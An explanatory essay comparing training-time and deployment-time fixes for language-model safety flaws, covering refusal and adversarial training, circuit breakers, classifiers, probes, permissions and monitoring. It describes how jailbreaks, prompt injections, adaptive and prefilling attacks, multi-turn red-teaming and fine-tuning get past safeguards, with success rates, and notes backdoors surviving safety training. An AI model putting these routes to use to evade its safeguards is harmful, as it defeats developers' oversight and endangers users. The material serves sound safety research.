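# Fixing AI Safety Flaws in Training or at Deployment: Which Holds Up Better

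## The two kinds of fix and what it means for one to be robust

A large language model is a program that produces text using a very large set of numbers called weights. Its developer sets the weights through training, in which software adjusts them to bring the model's outputs closer to a target, first using enormous amounts of text and later using examples of good and bad behaviour. The trained model then runs inside a larger system, either a chatbot or an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account). Companies that offer these systems want them to refuse some requests, such as for help with weapons or breaking into computer networks. They also want them to ignore strangers who try to turn them against their users, but people keep finding ways around both restrictions.

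A developer who learns of such a flaw can fix it in training or at deployment. A training-time fix changes the model's weights, or the data used to train them, to remove the flaw. Examples include refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and adversarial training, which puts attacks into the training examples so that the model learns to behave well under them. A deployment-time fix leaves the weights unchanged and instead changes the classifiers, written instructions, permissions or monitoring around the running model.

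Large developers use both kinds of fix together. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), a summary of research for policymakers, calls this strategy defence-in-depth, in which safeguards at several stages limit the damage when one fails. But safeguards cost money, get in the way of legitimate users, and fail under different conditions, so it matters which ones are preventing harm.

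### One request, from arrival to review

Suppose a user asks a company's chatbot for code that breaks into other people's computers. The system puts the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, in front of the request. The system prompt describes the service and lists what the model should decline. Rewriting it is a deployment-time fix, and usually the one that takes the least work.

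The next step is the input check, in which a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, reads the request and blocks it if it looks harmful. Anthropic relies heavily on such classifiers for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a request is blocked, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations as Claude Mythos 5. A deployment-time fix can therefore apply to only some customers.

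A request that passes the input check reaches the main model, which is the only stage where a training-time fix acts. If refusal training has worked, the model declines a harmful request that the input check missed. While the model is writing an answer, an activation probe can interrupt it. The probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's internal signals instead of its text. OpenAI added such probes, focused on sensitive domains, to two of its GPT-5.6 models. An output check then reads the text and can block it before the user sees it. Later, automated review looks across many conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal, and the company can close the account responsible.

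Agents also need a layer of permissions, which determine what the model can do regardless of what it writes, such as which files it can open or whether it can send an email without asking. Permissions limit the consequences of a harmful action the model attempts, but they don't stop it from attempting one.

Deployment-time fixes can be applied at half a dozen points in the chain, and training-time fixes at one. The number of points is a poor guide to strength, because each outside check works only while the company keeps running it, whereas the effects of training go wherever the weights go.

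### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its developer meant it to withhold. Jailbreaks differ greatly in how much they unlock. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this band of requests a safety margin. A minor jailbreak, in its terms, gets answers only to requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them with a single technique.

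Professional testers give most of their attention to universal jailbreaks because serious misuse takes many exchanges with the model, and a trick that works for only one question isn't enough. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), contrasts a model that once said something toxic with a recipe that consistently yields accurate harmful information. Anthropic has proposed a draft severity scale that rates a jailbreak by its breadth, how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker can get hold of it.

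In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the text makes the model act against its user's wishes. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a jailbreak defeats the intent of the model's designer, while a prompt injection defeats the intent of the user. Jailbreaks are mostly used to get content that could harm the public, while injections typically target particular people, for example by leaking their private data or deleting their files. A classifier that looks for dangerous subject matter may therefore miss an injection, because the action it causes can be an ordinary one, such as forwarding a document.

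Defences against both problems can be tested with static or adaptive attacks. A static attack comes from a fixed collection made before the defence existed, or without regard to it. An attacker develops an adaptive attack against the particular defence being tested, typically by trying something, watching the result and revising. How well an attacker can adapt depends partly on their access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who see only the model's final text, those who also see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and those who hold the weights and can observe everything inside the model.

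### Where the line runs

The two kinds of fix overlap in practice, because some deployment fixes are themselves made by training. A safety classifier is one example. In June 2026, Anthropic responded to a reported bypass of Fable 5 by training a better classifier. An activation probe is tied even more closely to the main model, since it works from that model's internal signals and may need refitting whenever they change. Even written instructions can be produced by something like training. Nasr and colleagues describe a defence, RPO, that finds its protective prompt by gradient-based optimisation, the same method used to adjust a model's weights.

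Retraining after release also makes it harder to separate training fixes from deployment fixes. In August 2026, OpenAI updated its GPT-5.6 models and kept the safeguards it had already described for them. Chatbot users can therefore receive new weights without any visible change in the product.

A fix counts as training-time if it changes the main model's weights, and as deployment-time if it does not. Classifiers, probes and optimised prompts are therefore deployment-time fixes, however much training went into them. Retraining the model is a training-time fix, even a year after launch. Some measures combine both kinds. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The model's ability to adjust its refusals is a training-time fix because it is in the weights, while the system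 that flags users is a deployment-time fix.

The rule is based on the weights because a developer that publishes a model releases its weights but not the checks around them. The rule is harder for people outside the company to apply. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that companies update many influential models without announcing it. When an attack stops working, a researcher often cannot tell whether the company retrained the model or added a filter.

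### Five measures of robustness

People who call a safeguard robust may have any of five measurements in mind.

Success rate under static attacks is the easiest measure to obtain. It is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets the forbidden result. Because the collection of attacks is fixed, a developer can rerun the test on every new version. OpenAI uses such regression tests to make sure that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods no longer work on Astra. These rates can mislead when used to compare the two kinds of fix. OpenAI runs its disallowed-content evaluations on the model without system-level safeguards, so the scores reflect training but not the classifiers. The opposite bias, in favor of output filters, can arise when another language model judges which attacks succeeded. Rando and colleagues note that a filter resembling the judge can score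 almost perfectly because both miss the same answers.

Adaptive attacks are a harder test than static ones, and the gap in success rates can be wide. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the two types of attack against a range of prompt-injection defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter). The most successful static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. On a second small model, from the Llama family, the gap was narrower, at 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences with the best static results let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. They included MetaSecAlign, which retrains the model, and PIGuard, a separate detector, so neither kind of fix was immune.

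A third measurement is the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, rather than a percentage. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique that unlocked answers about biological misuse. On the second, the same result took more than 7 hours and required a new technique. AISI has broken every system it has tested, including these two, so a yes-or-no test would have missed the improvement. Davies calls attack time a rough metric, and it varies with the subject. On one model, his team needed about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. AISI credits the progress to better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known holes, but attack time measures the whole system at once, so it can't show how much each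 contributed.

Robustness can also mean that a fix survives when others hold the weights. Anyone who downloads a model can leave out the classifiers, write new instructions and fine-tune it, meaning train it further on a smaller set of data. AISI reports that basic techniques can remove trained refusals from open-weight models with few resources. The attacker's task is easier because, as Rando and colleagues observe, the altered model only has to provide the harmful information and can get worse at other tasks.

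The last measure of robustness is how quickly a developer can repair a safeguard after it fails, on the assumption that every safeguard eventually will. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic announced its new classifier on 30 June, 18 days after the US government restricted the model over the reported bypass. The classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless coding requests more often, which shows that a quick repair can burden ordinary users. This measure doesn't apply to published weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

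A fix can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another because each varies something different: the attacker's ingenuity, who controls the system, or time. A classifier may take an expert attacker a full working day to get past and its developer only days to replace, but it offers no protection once someone runs the bare weights. Two defences that rely on marking or repeating parts of the prompt are quick to revise and allowed as little as 1% of static attacks through, but Nasr and colleagues got past both more than 95% of the time with an adaptive attack. Removing hazardous material from the training data has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. AISI sees early evidence that this can keep a model from learning harmful capabilities, which would help even after the weights are published, though it is unclear how precise the filtering can be. A developer who discovers a gap in the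 filtering has to go back to training, which is slow. Trained refusals also show that a training-time fix does not automatically survive once other people control the model.

### What a 1% success rate means

Two of the five measures are percentages, and a small percentage can mislead. Take an attack that succeeds 1% of the time, and suppose that each attempt is independent of the others. A single attempt fails with probability 0.99. All of 100 attempts fail with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 0.37. The chance of at least one success is therefore

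1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

An attacker who makes K attempts, each with success probability p, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, this probability exceeds 50% at the 69th attempt. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers the probability of success within 100 attempts from 63% to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. The extra 900 attempts may take very little effort for someone with a script that resends requests automatically.

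Real attacks can succeed either more often or less often than this model predicts. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts do better than earlier ones. Requests also differ in difficulty, so *The Great Pretender* (2026) gives each request its own success probability. In a test of 1,000 harmful requests with an average success rate of 1% per attempt, 100 attempts at each request will unlock about 630 of them if every request has a 1% chance, but only 10 if 10 requests always succeed and the other 990 never do.

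Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested whether repeating harmful requests would get harmful answers from Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight model. They used 50 requests in their original wording, with no jailbreak. When the model answered each request once, none of the answers counted as harmful. When it answered each request 100 times, a language model acting as judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A cruder judge, which counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, found at least one for every request, though some of those answers were incoherent or irrelevant.

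Repetition also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes, then over 100 independent answers it will credit the attacker with a success on 63% of requests, even if every answer is harmless. The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of attack. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, one family of attacks scored 96.0% with the crude judge and 2.7% with the stricter one. A reported success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts, the judge, and the rule for counting successes. The counting rule alone can determine whether the reported rate is high or low. An attack that works nine times in ten will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, but it will succeed in all ten only 35% of the time.

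The formula also shows that the two kinds of fix can reach the same score in different ways. If training lowers p from 1% to 0.1%, an attacker with 100 attempts has just under a 10% chance of succeeding. The chance is almost the same if p stays at 1% but monitoring closes the account after 10 attempts. Classifiers lower p too, so the split is not strict. The limit on attempts lasts only until the attacker opens more accounts, and it never applies to someone who has downloaded the weights. That person can run the model as often as they like and retrain it until p is no longer small.

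## The arguments for each side

Few researchers want only one kind of fix. They disagree about which kind to rely on more, partly because they have different flaws in mind. Someone worried about published weights and someone worried about phishing emails can both be right about their own case.

### The case for changing the model

A copy of a model contains only the weights. Classifiers, system prompts and account monitoring stay on the company's computers, so a fix that has to work on someone else's copy must be in the weights. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), which calls for hard limits on what models can do, accepts this for open-weight models because "the user can modify or bypass any component of the system pipeline". If the argument is right, a model running without outside checks will still withhold what its developer wanted withheld, even after a new owner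 fine-tunes it.

The part about fine-tuning is more doubtful because trained refusals can wear off. Siddiqui and colleagues put more trust in controlling the training data. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) think it matters when a model learned to be safe. Models are first pretrained on general text, then post-trained on far fewer examples. They argue that post-training often changes the weights only slightly, so the safety it adds may be shallow, and later training on something as harmless as mathematics can overwrite it. They call safety learned in pretraining "native safety" and expect it to last longer. But it is expensive to produce and exists only in the model that went through the process, which is often less useful for general work.

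A model must be able to interpret a request to carry it out, but a smaller classifier may not be able to interpret the same request. Attackers can look for requests that only the model can interpret. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) conclude in *Jailbroken* that safety mechanisms may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a condition they call "safety-capability parity". If they are right, the requests that get past a classifier should mostly be ones it could not interpret, and there should be more of them when a company upgrades its main model but keeps the old classifier.

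This is a good reason to distrust a weak classifier, but it doesn't show that the main model will do better. A model can understand a harmful request and still comply, because it may have learned to do more things than it has learned to refuse. The argument also doesn't apply to some deployment-time fixes. A company could pay to run a classifier as large as the main model, and an activation probe can use the main model's comprehension without a second large model.

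Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, make the most ambitious claim for training: "Safety cannot be bolted on; it must be built in." They compare a model to a child, who learns about violence and injustice in settings where adults explain them. They therefore rewrite much of the harmful text in the pretraining data as explanations, refusal dialogues and moral lessons. This assumes that reasons carry over to new cases better than bare examples. If so, a model that has learned why a request is dangerous should recognise the danger when someone words the request in an unfamiliar way, while a filter built from known attacks should miss it.

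To test this, a developer could keep some forms of harmful request out of training. A model taught with reasons should refuse more of those forms than a model taught with the same number of plain refusals, without refusing more harmless requests. Experience with adversarial training gives some reason to doubt this. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that adversarial training is only as good as the attacks it includes and often fails on others, which suggests that a model can learn the examples without learning the principle. Outside checks can also use reasons. *Foundation Models as Guardrails* (Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such checks, describes classifiers that write out a justification for each decision.

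Another argument for training is that a patch leaves the underlying ability in place. Blocking a jailbreak closes one route to the ability, but others may remain open. Maini and colleagues write that "alignment is *not* unlearning" and that methods applied after pretraining "merely redirect or suppress" harmful capabilities. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *TrapSuffix* that detecting one family of machine-generated attacks forces the defender to "chase an unbounded space with brittle rules and shifting signatures". They would rather fine-tune the model so that the search for such attacks fails or leaves a trace. If the argument holds, a patch for one jailbreak technique should leave unrelated techniques about as successful as before, while removing the ability should defeat all of them.

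The same reasoning counts against much of training. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish suppressing a capability, which hides it, from removing it, and they class refusal training mainly as suppression. Unlearning (training intended to erase particular knowledge) and some ways of controlling the training data are meant to remove capabilities. Even unlearning may leave traces that later re-emerge, and a capable model might combine harmless facts to work out what it never learned. Removal is rarely an option for prompt injection, because an injection may abuse an ability the user wants the agent to keep, such as sending email.

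### The case for changing what surrounds it

Attackers can change their approach in an afternoon, and an outside check lets developers respond without retraining the main model. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), publicised jailbreaks disappear quickly because companies can filter out the forbidden prompts before they reach the model. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Context Injection*, write that safety training can be expensive to repeat and "may not keep pace with newly emerging jailbreak patterns". They add that a defender who reaches a model only through a company's interface cannot change its weights. A company can also easily switch off a new filter if it blocks too many harmless requests, whereas undoing retraining means going back to the old weights and losing whatever else had improved.

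If this argument is right, a newly published technique will stop working sooner on systems that rely on outside checks. But many outside checks must themselves be trained. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a guardrail, another name for such a check, through six rounds of updates in production. Its guardrail has 1.7 billion weights, so much of the speed advantage comes from retraining a small model instead of a large one. Speed is also worth less if Du and colleagues are right that attackers have an endless supply of variants, because fast patching would then protect users only for as long as someone kept doing it.

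A separate check can also catch what the model misses. Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues describe guardrails as a layer that "can act independently of the model itself" and as a safety net for when it fails. How much this helps depends on whether the two fail on the same requests:

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(check fails, given that the model has failed).

Suppose one harmful request in ten gets past the model and one in ten gets past the check. If the failures are unrelated, one in a hundred gets past both. If the check misses exactly the requests that get past the model, one in ten still gets past both, and the check adds nothing. A tester can find out which case is closer to the truth by collecting harmful requests that got past the model and seeing whether the check catches them as often as it catches other harmful requests.

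It is hard to build a check that both understands unusual requests and fails independently of the model. A check built from the same kind of model, or one that reads the model's internal signals, is more likely to interpret a strange request correctly, but also more likely to share the model's mistakes. A very different check may fail on different requests simply because it is less capable. Adaptive attackers make the problem worse by searching for requests that both the model and the check get wrong.

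The best-known argument for deployment-time fixes is that harm often depends on who is asking and why. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) uses phishing emails as its main example. An email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment is ordinary unless the attachment is malicious, and the model never sees the attachment. The only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is therefore to make it refuse to write emails. Similarly, a model cannot tell whether an essay question is part of a homework assignment. The paper concludes that "defenses against misuse must primarily be located outside models".

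The argument for fixing flaws at deployment has three premises: honest and dishonest users can make identical requests, dishonest users can leave out the details that would give them away, and the model's weights contain no information about a particular user's circumstances. If these are right, training a model to refuse more of these requests should turn away honest users almost as often as dishonest ones. A defence that uses information beyond the request should do better. Narayanan and Kapoor say that finding misuse afterwards is far easier than building safety into the model, because an account may have made hundreds of queries and analysts can examine them together.

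*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) draws a similar contrast, based on traditional engineering. Safety engineers assess a self-driving car for the roads, speed limits and weather it will encounter, which the paper calls "downstream" safety. Safety work on the most advanced AI models is typically "upstream", which means it examines what a model can do apart from any particular use.

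Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports deployment-time fixes less than their title suggests. A classifier that reads a single request is missing the same facts that the model is missing. Against phishing, they recommend email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which are usually run by someone other than the AI company. Among deployment-time fixes, their argument favours account monitoring and access rules, because these use information from outside the request. Training can still help a model act on such information, as with GPT-6 Astra's stricter refusals for flagged users.

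The essay is mainly about misuse and says its argument applies less strongly to problems such as prompt injection. It accepts that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and that models should refuse to produce it. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that "blanket statements excluding one or the other are not helpful".

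Siddiqui and colleagues also consider context important, but they want some help, such as detailed guidance on making a pathogen deadlier, to be off limits in every context. Their reason is that a user can present a harmful request as an educational one, so refusals that depend on context can be manipulated. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is general biology, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering. If so, banning only the most dangerous help may not be enough. The two sides disagree about how much serious harm depends on requests that are dangerous whoever makes them.

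The last argument for leaving the weights alone is that the same weights produce all of a model's behaviour, so a change meant to fix one thing can damage another. Researchers call this drawback a safety tax, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes both lost capability and added complexity in it. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) lists excessive refusal, expensive retraining and lost usefulness among the drawbacks of training-time defences. Moving the safety work into pretraining doesn't remove the problem. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) explains that safety measures introduced too late may be superficial, while those introduced too early may hold back the model's general abilities.

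Retraining can also hide a flaw. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites evidence that backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model to appear on a particular cue, can persist through safety training, including adversarial training. A developer who tests such a model without the cue will think it has no backdoor. If this argument is right, unrelated abilities should decline after safety retraining, and some flaws that seemed gone should return after further fine-tuning or in unfamiliar conditions. Outside checks also have drawbacks, including false positives and slower answers. But a company can measure these by switching the check off, and it knows that the model behind the check has not changed.

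### The comparison with software security

One argument for fixing flaws in training is an analogy with software security. Software vulnerabilities traditionally come from programming mistakes, and a programmer can often correct one with what *Securing AI*, a publication from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls "a relatively simple and localized change to the code". Until that patch is ready, an administrator might add a firewall rule that blocks the known attack, but a slightly different attack may get through because the mistake is still there. If retraining is like the patch and a classifier is like the firewall rule, training is the proper fix.

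David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why comparing the two attacks can mislead. In an SQL injection, a visitor types text into a website's form and the site's database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it receives its instructions and the material it is reading as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Training a model to give priority to its real instructions, or adding a detector for planted ones, may reduce the risk, but he doubts that anything will eliminate it as parameterised queries did for databases.

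A jailbreak can't be traced to a single faulty line of code. The program that runs a language model performs the same kinds of calculation whether the answer is harmless or dangerous. The difference comes from billions of weights, many of which contribute to both. *Mind the Gaps* (2026), a paper on repairing models that write code, notes that people state their requirements in terms of text, while the model carries them out through its internal signals and weights. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, find that refusal depends on many separate internal features, and that a jailbreak can work by suppressing some of them. Other researchers have linked refusal to a single direction in a model's internal signals, but a direction is a pattern across many numbers, so it does not identify one faulty part.

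A software bug breaks a rule that a programmer can state, such as "never run a visitor's text as a command", but nobody can state as precisely which requests a chatbot should refuse. Developers give the model examples instead, and no one can check how it generalises from them to every possible input.

Some researchers try to find the weights responsible for a particular error and edit them directly. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, these edits are "local in nature" and often fail to generalise, so correcting one answer may leave closely related ones unchanged. *Mind the Gaps* cites studies in which long series of edits also degraded a model's general abilities.

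The software analogy is right that some deployment-time fixes are stopgaps. David C warns against filters that look for known malicious phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly. But retraining on a list of known attacks can have the same weakness, and neither a model nor a safety classifier has a faulty line of code to correct. Permissions come closest to ordinary software. If the program around an agent gives it no way to send email, no planted text can make it send any, and an engineer can confirm this by inspecting the program. David C recommends putting more effort into safeguards of this kind. For prompt injection, the closest thing to a proper patch is therefore a deployment-time fix, the reverse of what the analogy suggests. For a jailbreak that seeks dangerous information, there may be no action to forbid, and the closest equivalent is a model that never learned the information.

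The analogy also holds for how fixes reach users. CSET observes that users or their security teams often decide which software vulnerabilities to fix. Similarly, people who run a downloaded model decide whether to switch when its developer publishes a safer version, and anyone who wants to misuse the model can keep the old one.

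## Training a model to refuse under attack

Refusal training teaches a model from examples, so its strength under attack depends on how the model handles requests unlike those examples. Before 2025, trained defences tended to withstand the attacks their developers had used but fail against others. Results from 2026 are better but uneven, and one way of checking them is becoming less reliable: reading what a model writes as it reasons.

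### How refusal training works

Refusal training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair harmful requests with good refusals and adjust the model's weights to make each refusal more probable. They do this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the paired refusal. The loss is about 0.1 at a probability of 90% and about 4.6 at 1%, so training adjusts the weights most for the requests the model handles worst. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader (often another model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

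Both stages also need harmless requests, including some that sound alarming. Without them a model could reach a perfect score by refusing everything.

It isn't obvious which training stage contributes most to a model's safety. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind applied supervised fine-tuning to a version of Gemini that had only been pretrained. Most of the safety-relevant properties they looked at seemed to come from those two stages, not from later ones such as reinforcement learning. The researchers had expected otherwise, and they warn against assuming the same of other companies' models.

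### Adversarial training and its choice of attacks

Adversarial training adds attacks to the examples. Its textbook form puts one search inside another:

min over θ of E [ max over a in A of L(θ; a(x), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a harmful request from the training data, y for the refusal it should get, and L for the loss. A is a set of attacks, and a(x) is the request after attack a has disguised it. The inner search (max) finds the attack in A that makes the refusal least likely. The outer search (min) changes the weights to lower the loss on those attacks, averaged over all the requests (E). Developers alternate between the two searches, and they add a second term to train the model to answer harmless requests helpfully.

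The formula includes only the attacks in A. Suppose training could produce either of two models. Model 1 complies with 2% of attacks that use odd strings of characters and 80% of attacks written in fluent prose. Model 2 complies with 10% of each. If A contains only the character strings, training favours Model 1, which has the lower compliance rate on them. If A contains both families, training favours Model 2, because its worst-case rate is 10% and Model 1's is 80%. A developer who tested only with character strings would not discover that Model 1 complies with most prose attacks.

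Madry, Makelov and colleagues developed this approach for image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). They could define A exactly, as every image whose pixels differ from the original by no more than a small fixed amount. Nobody has an equivalent definition for language, where a disguised request may share no words with the original and still ask for the same thing. Developers of language models therefore fill A with whatever attacks they know how to generate.

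The developers of R2D2, a defence from early 2024, trained a small open-weight model against GCG, a program that uses a model's weights to search for character strings that defeat its refusals. Running the full search at every training step would have taken too much compute, so they kept a pool of attack strings and refined it a little at a time. GCG succeeded against the trained model about 6% of the time, compared with about 30% on Llama 2 chat models, which were among the most robust of the period. But when another language model attacked R2D2 by rewriting requests in ordinary prose, the most successful method worked about 60% of the time. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) later adapted an attack to R2D2 and broke it on every request tried.

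One response is to expand the set of attacks used in training and keep updating it. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained one model to write attacks and a target model on the safest of its own answers to them. The attacker then trained again on the attacks that still worked. After four rounds, the target's rate of unsafe answers had fallen by up to 84.7%. OpenAI later used a more powerful attacker model, GPT-Red, to train GPT-5.6 against prompt injections. An automated attacker produces a wider range of attacks than a fixed list, but the target still trains only on attacks that this attacker can generate. A good score against it may just mean that the two models have adapted to each other.

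### Why trained refusals give way

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave two explanations, still used by researchers, for why safety-trained models fail under attack. The first is competing objectives. Training teaches a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a request where refusing would mean failing at one of the first two. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may be able to read and answer a request in a form that none of its refusal examples used.

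"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) tested attacks built from the two ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. At least one attack succeeded on every request in a collection taken from the companies' own red-teaming. One kind of disguise worked on GPT-4 but failed on GPT-3.5, apparently because the weaker model couldn't read it. GPT-4's greater ability had therefore made it vulnerable to an attack that didn't work on its predecessor.

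The remedy depends on the explanation. If the cause is mismatched generalisation, a wider set of examples should help, and adversarial training with a large A is a reasonable way to provide them. Competing objectives are harder to train away, because a model can recognise a request as harmful, and have seen many like it in training, but still comply when something else in the prompt has more influence on its response.

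In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found a more specific weakness. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. They compared models before and after safety training at each token position and found that most of the difference was in the first few tokens. They then took the original Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training and gave harmful answers to about 69% of their test requests, and forced each answer to begin with a short refusal phrase. The harmful share fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Because a model without safety training can already complete a refusal, safety training can achieve most of its improvement on safety tests by changing how answers begin.

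The safety-trained Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 42% of the time when an attacker wrote the first five tokens of its answer, and 57% of the time when the attacker wrote the first 40.

Their remedy was to train the model on examples containing a harmful request, the opening of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. The openings varied in length, so the model practised stopping at different points. When an attacker supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the success rate fell from 42% to about 3%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57% to under 5%. GCG's success rate also fell, from about 37% to 18% on one set of requests and from 66% to 19% on another, even though the training examples contained no GCG attacks. The model was still far from robust to GCG, which succeeded almost one time in five.

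Newer models have the same weakness. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open-weight models released between September 2023 and December 2025. Letting the attacker write the start of the response multiplied the attack success rate by 3.4 on average. For Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, the rate rose from 0.6% to 96.5%. Attackers who could only add similar text to their own message gained far less. A company can remove much of this weakness at deployment by not letting customers write the start of a response, though Li and colleagues found that several commercial services offer that ability as a feature. Someone running downloaded weights can always write the start of the response.

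### Two methods that rely less on known attacks

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid choosing which attacks to train against. Jailbreaks vary endlessly, but the harmful answers they lead to are much alike, so the method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* trains on the internal signals that accompany those answers, regardless of how the user obtained them.

The developer first gathers two collections of text, one of harmful exchanges and one of ordinary conversations and proper refusals. A frozen copy of the original model reads both, and software records its internal signals at chosen layers. A second copy then trains to reduce

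c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h′)) + c₂ · ‖g − g′‖

where h and h′ are the two copies' signals on a harmful text, and g and g′ their signals on an ordinary one. The cosine is 1 when two signals point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Reducing the first term makes the new model's signals on harmful text unrelated to the old ones, and reducing the second keeps its signals on ordinary text where they were. The weight c₁ starts high and falls during training, while c₂ rises. If a jailbreak then gets the finished model to begin a harmful answer, the signals it needs to continue are gone, and it typically breaks off or produces nonsense.

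The average success rate of a range of automated attacks, none of them used in training, fell from about 38% to 4% on Llama 3 8B and from 77% to 10% on Mistral 7B. Scores on general ability tests fell by less than 1%, and the models refused slightly more harmless requests. Qi's finding helps explain why this worked better than ordinary refusals, since the disruption applies at any point in an answer and does not depend on the opening. But the method depends on its collection of harmful text, because it can only disrupt signals like the ones it recorded. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks later got past it.

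OpenAI took a different route with its reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, taught such models the text of the company's safety policy and how to apply it:

1. Researchers begin with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, with no safety training.
2. They give it a request together with the relevant part of the policy, and it writes out its reasoning and an answer.
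3. A judge model that also has the policy scores the results, and the researchers keep the best.
4. They delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what remains, so that it has to recall the rules itself.
5. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores further answers against the policy. It sees the answer and not the reasoning.

Ordinary refusal training leaves a model to infer the rules from examples, whereas this method teaches it the rules directly and has it practise applying them. This should help with mismatched generalisation, because a model that has worked out what a disguised request means can apply the same policy as it would to an undisguised one. OpenAI's o1, trained in this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. In the most informative test, a model was trained without any examples in languages other than English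 or in unusual encodings. It resisted attacks of both kinds about as well as a model that had trained on such examples.

OpenAI still relies on the idea, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) credits reasoning with letting its models follow specific policies and resist attempts to get around them. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the three safest open-weight models were all reasoning models, two of them OpenAI's. But reasoning alone can't be enough. DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models, made by distillation (training one model to imitate another's answers), were among the most vulnerable and were consistently less safe than the models they started from. The two groups differ in training data, size and developer, so the comparison can't show how much of the safety came from reasoning.

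### Attacks the models had not seen

By mid-2024, automated attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against several trained defences. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Nathaniel Li, Ziwen Han and colleagues (2024) had professional human red-teamers attack these defences. The defences included circuit breakers and a method that, like Qi's remedy, trains a model to turn back partway through a harmful answer. The testers had only a chat window, but they could hold a conversation over many turns. Their success rates reached more than 70%. The study yielded 537 successful jailbreak conversations containing 2,912 prompts.

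That experiment used people instead of programs and long conversations instead of single messages, so its result doesn't show which change mattered more. The people did better even though they had less access than the programs, some of which could read the model's weights. The earlier single-digit rates had mostly measured how well the defences handled one style of attack.

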